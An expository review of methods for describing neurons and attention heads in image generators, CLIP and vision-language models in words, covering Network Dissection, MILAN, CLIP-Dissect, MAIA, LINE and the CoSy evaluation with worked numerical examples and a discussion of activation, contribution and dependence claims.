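# Describing neurons and attention heads in image generators and vision-language models in words

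## What a unit is and what a label claims about it

Neural networks that make or interpret pictures consist of many thousands of small parts, usually called units. One branch of interpretability research (the study of how trained networks work inside) tries to describe these units one at a time in ordinary language. A researcher picks a unit, gathers evidence about it and gives it a label, which can be a word, a phrase or a sentence, such as "tree" or "the letter V". This work began with networks that classify photographs, then spread to image generators and to models that connect images with text.

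A typical case comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a caption match. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) labelled one component in the last layer of a large CLIP model "counting", because the sentences that best matched the variation in its output included "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people" and "The number fifteen". The label could mean that the component responds to pictures of several things, that it puts information about number into CLIP's summary of a picture, or that CLIP could not tell four people from six without it. The matching sentences are evidence about what the component puts into the summary, but they don't show whether CLIP would miscount if someone removed it.

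### Four kinds of model

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator learns to tell the generator's pictures from real photographs. After training, only the generator is needed to make images. Its early layers produce stacks of small grids of numbers, and its later layers turn these into pixels. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generators that each produce one type of scene, such as churches or kitchens. These generators take no text input.

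CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder but does not generate images. Both encoders turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) in the same space. Training moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To classify a photograph, one encodes a sentence for each class, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and picks the sentence whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. Because the encoders share a space, one can also compare a direction in the image encoder's output with a sentence, and the text labels for CLIP depend on this comparison.

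Diffusion models produce images by removing noise. Training mixes a clean image z₀ with random noise ε to give zₜ = αₜz₀ + σₜε, which contains less image and more noise as t grows. The network learns to predict the noise from this mixture, t and usually a text prompt. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise present and removes a little of it. Most current versions work on a compressed form of the image and decode it into pixels at the end.

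The prompt passes through a text encoder, often CLIP's. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of diffusion models, did the denoising with a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image grid and then enlarges it. Cross-attention in the U-Net brought information from the words of the prompt into each image position. Stable Diffusion 3 replaced the U-Net with a transformer, which handles the image as a sequence of patches. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) examines a version with 24 transformer blocks that takes 28 denoising steps for each picture. Each unit therefore responds 28 times per picture, and a label that fits it near the end of denoising may not fit it near the start.

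A generative vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text, so the output to explain is a sequence of words. According to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025), these models commonly connect a vision encoder, such as CLIP's, to a large language model through a small bridge module trained on image-text pairs to link the two.

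### Neurons, heads and the running sum

A typical network layer multiplies its input by learned weights and passes each result through a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each coordinate of the output is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) formally defines a neuron as a function f(x) from an input x to an activation. A convolutional network applies the same weights across the whole image, so each channel produces a grid of activations, called its activation map, and the whole channel counts as one neuron. Other papers use the word differently. Lin and colleagues list studies that call an activation value a neuron and others that mean a dimension of a layer's output, while they use the word for an element of a layer's parameters. Neuron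 counts from different papers therefore may not be comparable, even when both count neurons that respond to the same thing, such as snow.

Attention heads are parts of transformers, the architecture used in the CLIP models discussed here, newer diffusion models and language models. A transformer works on a sequence of positions. In CLIP's image encoder, these are the patches of the image plus one extra position, the class token, whose final value becomes the image's vector. For each position, a head computes a weight for every position, with the weights summing to one. It multiplies the content of each position by its weight and by a learned matrix, then adds up the results. This copies information from some positions to others. The heads in a layer (16 in the CLIP model with the "counting" head) do this in parallel, each with its own weights and matrix.

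An attention head is awkward to label because its output is a vector. A neuron responds to a picture more or less strongly, but a head's output can move in many directions as the picture changes, and a label has to describe them. This is why the "counting" head came with a list of sentences. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) allows any part of a network that can have an independent meaning to be a unit, but it covers only units whose activation is a single number, which excludes attention heads. Work on CLIP still treats heads as units.

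Neurons and heads both write into the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds. A layer reads the current total, computes something from it and adds the result. At the end the stream holds

starting value + (attention output of layer 1) + (neuron output of layer 1) + … + (attention output of the last layer) + (neuron output of the last layer).

The attention output of a layer is in turn a sum over its heads, so a researcher can isolate one head's term and see what it adds to the output. This is the head's direct effect. But later layers also read the stream, so altering a head in an early layer changes what they compute. The resulting change in the output is the indirect effect, and the total effect combines the two. Gandelsman and colleagues analysed only direct effects and name this as a limitation. It probably matters little for the "counting" head, because almost no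 computation comes after the last attention layer, but the indirect effect can be large for units in early layers.

### Three claims behind one label

Someone who labels a unit "snow" may be making an activation claim, which is that the unit is active on pictures with snow and inactive on others. Oikarinen and colleagues call such labels input-based and say that most labels are of this type. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations* makes the claim precise by treating the concept as a second function c(x), which in the simplest case is 1 when a picture contains snow and 0 when it does not. The more similar f and c are by some chosen measure, such as correlation, the better the label. For a GAN the claim needs rewording, because the generator's input is random numbers rather than a picture. Bau and colleagues compare a unit's activation map with the objects in the picture that the generator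 produces.

A contribution claim is about what a unit adds to the output when it is active. This can differ from what activates the unit, even when both are easy to name. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, and that makes the model more likely to write about war. The two are connected because the feature promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", but a label based only on the activating text would have left out war.

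The same researchers tested activation and contribution separately on several thousand features and neurons. To test contribution, they forced a feature to a high value while the model continued neutral openings such as "I think". A second language model was then given these continuations, along with two sets from random features, and asked which set fitted the label. Labels written from activating text were better at predicting activation, while those written from the feature's effect on the output usually did better on the contribution test, by margins of up to 15 to 30 per cent. Combining the two did best overall. All of the models were text-only, so the size of the gap may differ for images.

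Third, a label may claim dependence, meaning that the model would behave differently without the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues group contribution and dependence together as "output-based", but when several units do the same job, each can contribute to the output without the model depending on it.

In an invented example, an image classifier chooses between "ski slope" and "beach". One of its neurons is active on every picture with snow and on no others, so the activation claim holds without exception. When active, it adds 1 point to the score for "ski slope". A second neuron, active on the same pictures, adds 6 points, and "beach" always scores 3, so the classifier answers "ski slope" by 7 to 3. Without the first neuron, it still answers "ski slope", by 6 to 3, on every snow picture in the test. The first neuron detects snow perfectly and contributes to the right answer, but the classifier's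 answers do not depend on it. If its outgoing weights were zero, the contribution claim would also be false, and nobody could tell from the pictures that activate it.

Real classifiers contain similar units. Class selectivity measures how much more strongly a unit responds to one class of pictures than to the rest, and highly selective units are easy to label. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared units' selectivity with the damage caused by removing them. In networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had minimal impact. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428.

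*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objected to judging a unit's importance by overall accuracy. Removing one unit tended to significantly reduce accuracy on a few classes even when accuracy over all classes hardly changed, and the unit's selectivity predicted that narrower damage reasonably well. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) attributes part of the confusion to redundancy across units. It also cites experiments that penalized class selectivity during training, which showed that networks do not need selectivity and that in some cases it impairs them.

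The invented neuron shows how the two 2018 findings can both be true. Suppose the second neuron supplies only 2.5 points on dim photographs. "Ski slope" then wins by 3.5 to 3 with the first neuron, but "beach" wins by 3 to 2.5 without it. If one photograph in two hundred is that dim, removing the first neuron barely changes overall accuracy, even though the model now misclassifies every dim photograph. A claim that a model depends on a unit is therefore incomplete unless it says which behaviour depends on it.

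*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied a harsher test to existing labels for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a text-only language model. GPT-4 had written the labels and scored them as highly accurate. The neurons activated on 64 per cent of the test sentences that fitted their labels, and only half of the sentences that activated them fitted the labels. The study also tested whether the model's output depended on the neurons as the labels suggested. If a neuron labelled "years" carries the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", then giving it the value it takes on a prompt with another year should change the answer to match. The study found no evidence that the neurons played the causal part their labels suggested. This is weaker evidence of a gap between activation and dependence than the classifier experiments provide,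 because the labels were already poor descriptions of what activated the neurons. In the classifier experiments, measurements had shown that the units were selective.

### Units with several meanings

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. If the snow neuron were equally active on violins, "snow" would describe only half of what it does, and a researcher whose picture collection held no violins could not discover this. Oikarinen and colleagues mention a similar 2021 finding that neurons in the language model BERT that looked interpretable on one dataset seemed to do something completely different on another. They also doubt that every neuron has a single correct description, partly because some units are polysemantic and partly because some respond to graphical patterns that are hard to put into words. Polysemanticity also complicates interventions, because deleting the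 neuron to remove snow would affect violins too.

An odd list of labels does not prove that a unit is polysemantic. One head in CLIP's layer 20 received the labels "A bowl", "A bottle", "Nostalgic pathways", "A laptop" and "Reflective ocean view". Gandelsman and colleagues consider three explanations for a head without a clear role: the head may correspond to no coherent property, the pool of candidate sentences may lack the right description, or several heads may have a coherent role only together.

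### Who labelled what

David Bau's group first labelled units of image classifiers in 2017 by comparing activation maps with regions that people had marked and named. *GAN Dissection* applied the method to image generators, using a segmentation model (a network that assigns every pixel to a class) instead of human annotators. Labels could come only from a fixed list of 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials, with extra entries for the top, bottom, left and right of each object. The group points out that a unit that correlates with an object may not cause it to appear, so they also switched sets of units off and on to see whether objects vanished or appeared.

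Amil Dravid and colleagues, in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), matched units across models without using words. They ran the same images through eight models, including GANs, classifiers and CLIP, and looked for units whose activation maps were correlated. They typically found around 50 shared concepts per dataset, and a person has to look at the maps to say what each one is. Because the method doesn't depend on a fixed vocabulary of objects, it can find contours and shading as readily as hands and fish.

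Gandelsman's group introduced sentences as labels, using CLIP's own text encoder to label the attention heads of its image encoder. CLIP does not generate images or text, so these labels describe how a model encodes an image. A diffusion model's use of CLIP is not enough to make the labels apply to it, since Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder rather than the image encoder. The labels are more relevant to vision-language models that use the image encoder, though the language model may not use all the information the labelled heads provide.

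Labels for diffusion models and for models that write text came later, mostly from other researchers. In early 2025, Lin and colleagues cited scattered studies, including one on neurons that turn visual input into words and another on neurons tied to memorised training images. But they judged text explanations of internal components "largely underexplored" beyond CLIP, especially for image and video generators. In 2026, Yamamoto and colleagues called natural-language approaches to visual generative models "underdeveloped".

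## Labels drawn from the images that activate a unit

The most common way to label a unit starts with its top-activating images, the pictures in a dataset to which it responds most strongly. If they all show snow, a person labels the unit "snow". This is slow for thousands of units, so since 2017 researchers have automated first the comparison between pictures and concepts, then the wording of the label, and more recently the search for further pictures. These methods apply to neurons but not to attention heads, whose output is a vector.

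### Comparing activation maps with named regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) treats each neuron of an image classifier as if it were meant to outline one kind of thing in a photograph, and checks which kind it outlines best. It compares each neuron with 1,197 concepts, using labelled image regions from Broden, a dataset that merges five existing ones and covers scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours.

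1. Run every picture through the network and record the neuron's activation map.
2. Find the value that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all pictures. This value is the threshold.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its picture, filling in values between the grid points, and mark the pixels that reach the threshold as active.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both active and marked with the concept (the intersection), and the pixels that are active, marked or both (the union). Add up both counts over the dataset and divide the first by the second.

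The intersection over union, or IoU, is the number of pixels where the neuron is active and people marked the concept, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Suppose a neuron is active on 400 pixels, people marked 500 pixels as tree, and 300 pixels are in both groups. The union is 400 + 500 − 300 = 600 pixels, and the IoU is 300/600 = 0.5. If the neuron were also active on 500 more pixels without trees, the union would grow to 1,100 and the IoU would fall to 0.27. The IoU also falls when the neuron is inactive on more of the tree pixels.

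A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and if several concepts pass, it is labelled with the highest-scoring one. In the example, 35 shared pixels would have been enough. The 0.04 cutoff is stricter than it looks, because the threshold in step 2 leaves only about 0.5 per cent of the dataset's pixels active, which limits how high a score can go. If trees covered 5 per cent of the dataset, a neuron active only on trees would cover about a tenth of the tree pixels and score about 0.1. The label "tree" therefore means that the neuron's strongest responses tend to fall on trees, though most trees may leave it below the threshold.

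To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed crowdworkers 15 highlighted image patches per neuron and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The neurons came from AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognise places. Among neurons that people had already been able to describe, the workers accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 per cent of the automatic labels and 82 per cent of the human ones, because Broden's words for colours and textures fitted only a minority of the neurons there.

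If a neuron responds to a concept missing from a fixed vocabulary, it scores badly on every entry and appears to have no clear meaning. A list of single concepts also can't describe relations between things. For example, one neuron in a scene classifier is active on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass without animals nearby. The label "grass" would fit the active pixels but wrongly imply that the neuron responds to grass in general.

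The same study tested whether single neurons are the right units to label. The researchers replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation, which loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, so neurons match nameable concepts far better than arbitrary mixtures do. But if the next layer first undoes the rotation, the network gives exactly the same answers as the original, so two networks can behave identically even when one has far fewer nameable units.

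### Labels in free wording

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, did away with the fixed list. Their method, MILAN, represents a neuron by its 15 top-activating images with the active regions highlighted. It then looks for the phrase d that has the highest pointwise mutual information with this set of regions E:

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

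The first term measures how likely a person would be to describe these regions with d, and the second how likely people are to use d for neurons in general. For the neuron for grass near animals, people might call the regions "animals" with probability 0.10 and "grass near animals" with probability 0.06 (these numbers are invented), so an ordinary captioning model would choose "animals". But if people use "animals" for 5 per cent of all neurons and "grass near animals" for 0.05 per cent, the first phrase is only 2 times as likely for this neuron as for neurons in general, while the second is 120 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.7 and 4.8, so "grass near animals" scores higher.

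In practice, the full penalty led to clumsy phrases because it also applies to common words such as "the". MILAN therefore multiplies the second term by 0.2 and uses the formula only to rank captions that are already likely. With the invented numbers, "grass near animals" still has the higher score, −1.29 against −1.70.

Both probabilities come from networks trained on human descriptions. The team collected descriptions of about 20,000 neurons in seven models, from three people per neuron. More than 40 per cent of the neurons belonged to BigGAN, an image generator, so MILAN covers generators as well as classifiers.

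To measure agreement with people, the team used BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's representations of their words. On classifiers that were not in MILAN's training data, MILAN's labels scored between 0.31 and 0.38 against the human descriptions, and Network Dissection's scored between 0.21 and 0.25. The same captioning model without the penalty scored between 0.27 and 0.34, so the penalty accounts for only part of the gain. On BigGAN, MILAN scored about 0.5 when trained on other neurons from the same generator, but 0.34 when trained only on classifiers. Hernandez and colleagues present these comparisons as a sanity check, not as evidence that the labels are useful.

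MILAN mislabelled some neurons. It labelled one "noodle dishes", though a person had described the same neuron as responding to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects. It labelled a BigGAN neuron that responded to sea life "similar color patterns". Another neuron was active on the crowd in sports photographs, but MILAN labelled it "athletes", describing the rest of the picture instead of the highlighted part.

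*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to label neurons without human descriptions. It takes any collection of unlabelled pictures and any list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English, and uses CLIP's two encoders to compute the similarity between every picture and every word. The network under study then processes the same pictures, and the method averages the neuron's activation map for each picture into one number. The neuron's label is the word whose similarities to the pictures best match these numbers.

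Much depends on what "best match" means. The output neurons of a classifier offer a test, because the correct label for each is the name of its class. On ResNet-50, a classifier for the 1,000 classes of the photograph collection ImageNet, plain cosine similarity over all pictures found the right name for 15.9 per cent of output neurons. A measure called SoftWPMI found it for 95 per cent. Its score for a word t is

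Σₓ log[1 + m(x)(p(t | x) − 1)] − λ log p(t)

where p(t | x) is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word for picture x, and m(x) is the assumed probability that the picture belongs among the neuron's examples. The last term is a penalty for words that fit every neuron, as in MILAN. The value of m falls from 0.998 for the top-activating picture to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. Where m is zero, the logarithm is zero too and the picture drops out. SoftWPMI thus does better than cosine similarity while ignoring all but 100 pictures. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that cosine similarity gives too much weight to pictures on which the neuron is hardly active.

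CLIP-Dissect is also fast. It labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection more than four hours. Neurons inside the network have no correct labels to compare with, so two evaluators checked CLIP-Dissect's labels against the ten images that activated each neuron most. They found a good match for about 65 per cent of 500 neurons.

Using CLIP to judge labels brings in CLIP's own associations. When the pictures came from CIFAR-100, which contains no birds, the method still named 22 of 59 bird-species neurons correctly, and identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. But these associations can also cause mistakes. The method labelled a neuron that probably detects stripes "zebra" and one that probably detects blue "underwater", and it missed that another was active on white backgrounds. Averaging the activation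 map makes such mistakes more likely, because it discards where in the picture the neuron was active.

Later methods restored this information or gave the pictures to a language model. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, cover parts of a picture in turn to find the region that activates the neuron. CLIP then matches that region with phrases GPT-3 wrote about each class, which yields labels such as "a clock face with numbers or markings".

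In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) instead arranged a neuron's pictures in a grid to form one image and asked GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, what they had in common. The method labelled 99 of the first 100 output neurons of ResNet-50, compared with 11 for FALCON, which takes its words from a large set of captioned web images. On a version of CLIP's image encoder, MILAN had labelled 168 of 512 neurons "text", but GPT-4V could often say which word or kind of text a neuron responded to, such as text from video games.

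GPT-4V tended to refuse when the images had no obvious common theme, which is one reason the researchers filtered them first. Of the 50 top-activating images, they kept the 36 that were most alike according to CLIP. This makes a single label easier to find, but if a polysemantic neuron responds to snow and violins, the filter could remove all the violin images.

The images that most activate a neuron may not show which of several features that appear together it responds to. For example, the output neuron for the class "tench", a freshwater fish, received the label "people holding fish". That label may accurately summarize the pictures, but the neuron's job in the classifier is to score the class tench. If most photographs of tench show an angler with a catch, we cannot tell from the top-activating images whether the neuron responds to the fish, the person or the pose. To find out, somebody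 has to find or make a picture of a tench on its own and test the neuron on it.

### Making pictures to test a guess

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built an agent called MAIA from GPT-4V and a set of tools. The tools let it fetch the 15 ImageNet pictures that most activate a neuron, generate new pictures with Stable Diffusion, edit pictures by written instruction, and measure the neuron's activation on any of them. GPT-4V writes a short program for each experiment, receives the activations along with pictures of the active regions, and revises its hypothesis until it settles on a description and a short label.

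In one experiment MAIA compared a bow tie on a pet with a bow tie on a child, and in another it added antelope horns to a horse. Few photographs show a horse with horns, but the edited picture helps distinguish a response to horns from a response to antelopes.

The team tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three models: the classifier ResNet-152; DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels; and a version of CLIP's image encoder. Human experts labelled a quarter of the neurons using the same tools as MAIA. For every label from MAIA, MILAN or an expert, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and seven for pictures that should not. A second copy of GPT-4 then chose, from the pooled prompts, the seven that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least. An image generator drew the pictures, and the team measured the neuron's activation on them.

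Pictures that fitted MAIA's labels activated the neurons more than those that fitted MILAN's in all three models, and often about as much as those that fitted the experts' labels. Pooling the methods' prompts helps to expose incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs and one method labels it "trains", GPT-4 may pick another method's dog prompt as unrelated to that label, and the dog picture will then activate the neuron strongly. But the test depends on the labelling methods producing relevant prompts, as Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge, so it will include no dog pictures if no method produces a dog prompt.

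MAIA still needed human guidance, because it tended to look for confirmation of its first idea and to draw conclusions from a few pictures. Its designers had tried to limit this by letting it send pictures to a fresh copy of GPT-4V that had not been shown the earlier experiments. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with the newer GPT-4o, and the first run produced no description for roughly 10 neurons of a ResNet and 20 of a vision transformer. The study also tried three open models in place of GPT-4o, but they wrote code that did not run and lost track of the images in long prompts.

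Later systems loosened some of these limits. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's tools and lets the agent reuse results from earlier experiments. In October 2026, *AnyBottle* gave locally run models a shortened version of MAIA's instructions and prompted them to conclude after 25 rounds.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, April 2026) uses a fixed loop instead of an agent that plans its own experiments. It first measures a neuron's activation on 50 pictures from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It then puts the names of the five classes that activate the neuron most on a scoreboard, along with five random class names. In each of ten rounds, a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B) reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept. The image generator SDXL draws five pictures of the concept, and the neuron's average activation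 on them becomes the concept's score. After the last round, the language model proposes a broader concept that unites the top three, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the label.

For one neuron, the scoreboard began with entries such as "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the language model eventually proposed "weightlifting", which scored higher than the broader "table-based exercise". On average, the language model proposed the best-scoring label for 25 per cent of neurons. For the rest, one of the initial class names still scored highest.

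Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 100 neurons from the late layers of each of six networks. Four were ResNets (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, each in one version trained on ImageNet and one trained on Places365, a set of scene photographs), and two were vision transformers, one of them DINOv3. The CoSy benchmark scores a label by the probability that a generated picture of it activates the neuron more than an ordinary photograph does. LINE's labels averaged 0.95 and CLIP-Dissect's averaged 0.84. Describe-and-Dissect, which captions cropped parts of the top-activating images and has a language model summarise the captions, averaged 0.76, although a bug in its code affected the results on transformers.

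CoSy favours LINE to some extent because both generate images with SDXL. LINE picks the label whose SDXL images activate the neuron most, and CoSy then checks whether SDXL images of that label activate the neuron. When the team switched LINE to a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

The loop's results also depend on the initial labels. LINE failed to discover a feature related to graduation attire, which the team attributes partly to initial ImageNet labels unrelated to it. With a polysemantic neuron, the search may keep refining one meaning and never try the others.

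### The rest of the unit's range

Each of these methods bases its labels on a small share of the possible pictures. Network Dissection uses the top half per cent of positions, MILAN uses 15 pictures and CLIP-Dissect uses 100, while LINE searches for the pictures that produce the highest activation. MAIA can in principle explore weaker responses, but it often begins with the top 15 pictures. The selection matters because a neuron can respond to different things at different activation strengths.

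Oikarinen and Weng also examined pictures that activated some of their most interpretable neurons less strongly. The labels matched the top 0.1 per cent of pictures quite well, but many pictures sampled from the top 1 and 5 per cent showed other things only slightly related to the label. Colour labels fit these lower-ranked pictures better than object labels did.

Some of this drift is unavoidable. ImageNet's validation set contains 50 pictures of each class among 50,000, or 0.1 per cent, so even a neuron that detects one class perfectly must have other pictures ranked after its top 50. Whether the label is wrong depends on how active the neuron still is on those other pictures.

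In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 10 on 50 pictures of snow, 2 on 5,000 pictures of white walls and 0 on everything else. Its top 50 images all show snow, which suggests the label "snow". But its activations total 500 on snow and 10,000 on walls, so walls account for about 95 per cent of the total. If the next layer responds only to values above 5, "snow" is still a good label. If it responds in proportion to the activation, most of the neuron's total effect on that layer comes from white walls, and a method that uses only the top 50 images would not detect this.

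Some recent work shows the labelling model more of the activation range. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a language model captions of image patches, along with the activation on each patch on a scale from 0 to 10. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) still uses the older approach of writing each description from top-activating samples, at most five of them, but then checks the description on other samples, including random ones.

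LINE also addresses the question, using a test that needs no generated pictures. The test runs a whole dataset through each network and correlates the neuron's activation with the similarity between picture and label according to SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. LINE's labels had the highest average correlation, at 0.047, against 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. The paper concludes that its labels fit the full range of activations and not only the top. But a correlation of 0.047 corresponds to only about 0.2 per cent of the variation in activation. Values near 1 are not to be expected, because SigLIP's similarities are imperfect and most labels fit few pictures. Correlations this small may be enough to rank the methods, but they hardly support a claim about the full range.

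### What later layers do with the activation

Even a label that fit the neuron's whole activation range would describe only what activates the neuron. The images used to produce the label would be the same no matter what later layers did with the neuron's output.

Oikarinen and Weng tested how well neuron labels predict a network's output. For each picture, they found the neuron in ResNet-50's last hidden layer that contributed most to the predicted class, measured as its activation times its outgoing weight. They then guessed the class from that neuron's label alone. CLIP-Dissect's labels led to the right class for 10.3 per cent of pictures, Network Dissection's for 3.4 per cent and MILAN's for 2.3 per cent. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time, so the labels do carry information about the output. Most guesses were still wrong, probably in part because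 some labels were poor. Oikarinen and Weng also note that the top-contributing neuron often has a completely different role from the class it supports.

Removing neurons gives more direct evidence of what a model uses them for, and GAN Dissection did this in image generators. Zhao and colleagues removed a neuron labelled "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado" from a classifier, and accuracy on the class "guacamole" fell by 84 per cent. The classifier clearly depended on this neuron to recognise what activates it. However, this was one of a few examples chosen for display, and the neuron was in the last convolutional layer, close to the class outputs.

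Hernandez and colleagues asked whether the wording of a label predicts how much a neuron matters. They deleted neurons from ResNet-18 in order of how many adjectives or prepositions their labels contained, and accuracy fell faster than with random deletions. Accuracy fell more slowly when they began with neurons whose labels combined very different words, such as "dog faces and cupcakes". However, neurons with adjectives in their labels are most common in early layers, and neurons with mixed labels are most common in late layers, so some of the difference may come from the layer rather than from what the label describes.

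Researchers used MILAN's labels to audit 12 classifiers trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. They searched the labels for words such as "face" and "nose" and inspected the matching neurons by hand. They found 142 face neurons, compared with 213 in classifiers trained on the ordinary pictures, so blurring had reduced their number without eliminating them. Some of the 142 seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces. The audit did not intervene on the neurons to test whether any classification depended on them.

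The second application did test behaviour, using a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes with the correct class name written in the corner of half the training pictures. The network reached 58.8 per cent accuracy on test pictures with a random class name in the corner, against 69.9 per cent on pictures without the misleading text. MILAN's labels mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. The researchers deleted these neurons one at a time, beginning with those that mattered least for ordinary accuracy. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the misleading pictures had risen by 4.9 points. When they chose the number of deletions without using any misleading pictures, the gain was 3.1 points.

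Deleting neurons in the same order but ignoring their labels gained less than 1 point, so the labels had helped to find neurons that contributed to the errors. Deleting neurons chosen by label still recovered less than half of the 11 points lost to the misleading text. Either the text also influenced the output through neurons other than the 13 deleted, or deleting those 13 damaged something else the network needed.

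## Tests of whether a label predicts a unit's responses

If the label "snow" is accurate, the neuron should be active on pictures of snow that weren't used to choose the label, and inactive on pictures without snow. Testing a label therefore requires new pictures, a way to decide which ones fit the label, and a score that compares these decisions with the neuron's activations. People have already marked which pictures fit each label in Network Dissection's fixed vocabulary. Nobody has marked a collection for labels like "a clock face with numbers or markings", so several teams use an image generator to make the pictures.

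### Generated pictures against ordinary ones

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned this idea into a procedure that can compare different labelling methods.

1. Put the label into a prompt, such as "realistic photo of a close up of snow", and have the image generator SDXL draw 50 pictures.
2. Run these through the network, along with a control set of ordinary photographs, usually from the validation set of the network's own training data. Average the neuron's activation map into one number per picture.
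3. Compare the activations on the generated pictures, A₁, with those on the control pictures, A₀.

CoSy uses two scores for the comparison. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) considers every possible pair of one control picture and one generated picture, and is the share of pairs in which the generated picture has the higher activation:

AUC = Σₐ Σ_b 1[a < b] / (|A₀| · |A₁|)

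Here a runs over the control activations, b runs over the generated ones, and 1[a < b] is 1 if a is smaller than b and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means that every generated picture beats every control picture, and 0.5 is what a random label would get. The mean activation difference, or MAD, also takes the size of the gap into account:

MAD = (mean of A₁ − mean of A₀) / (standard deviation of A₀)

Suppose the activations are 5, 7 and 9 on three generated pictures and 1, 2, 3 and 6 on four controls. The generated picture has the higher activation in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.92. The means are 7 and 3 and the standard deviation of the controls is 2.16, so the MAD is (7 − 3) / 2.16 = 1.85. If the 9 were a 90, the AUC would stay the same but the MAD would rise to 14.4.

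Both scores would be misleading if networks responded differently to generated pictures than to photographs. Kopf and colleagues checked this on the output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, where the class name is the correct label. Generated pictures of a class activated its neuron slightly more than photographs did, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen class names had between 0.44 and 0.49. Regenerating the pictures for six classes with ten random seeds hardly changed the AUC.

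These checks show that CoSy can distinguish a correct label from an arbitrary one, but most disputes about labels are between a correct label and a nearly correct one, which are harder to distinguish.

The team then compared three labelling methods, MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, on 50 neurons from a late layer of each of six networks. INVERT uses annotated photographs and picks the annotation whose photographs the neuron's activation best separates from the rest. Averaged over the six networks, the AUC was 0.89 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.88 for INVERT and 0.56 for MILAN. INVERT had the highest or joint highest AUC on five networks, but CLIP-Dissect had a higher MAD than INVERT on five. Kopf and colleagues point out that INVERT may have an advantage on AUC because it chooses its labels by maximising AUC. Several of CoSy's creators, including Kopf, also worked on INVERT. The results suggest that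 CLIP-Dissect and INVERT did about equally well and that MILAN did much worse.

The scores were also lower in the earlier layers of ResNet-18. Neurons there tend to detect simple patterns, but the labelling methods generally described something more complex.

### When the generator draws the concept badly

MILAN's low score is hard to interpret. Kopf and colleagues think that SDXL's difficulty in drawing some of MILAN's labels, such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", probably explains much of the result. A neuron may fail to respond to the pictures because its label is wrong or because the pictures don't match the label. The team argues that a label should be understandable to people, so trouble with drawing it is partly the label's fault. This argument is reasonable for "nothing" but not for "white areas", which people can easily picture.

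To check the drawings, the team used CLIP to measure how similar SDXL's pictures of 50 ImageNet classes were to real photographs of the same classes. The average similarity was 0.72 with the close-up prompt and 0.64 with a prompt that asked for a painting. For scenes from Places365, a plain "photo of" prompt worked better than a close-up, so the team changed the prompt for networks trained on scenes. This check requires a collection of photographs of the concept, and free-form labels often have none.

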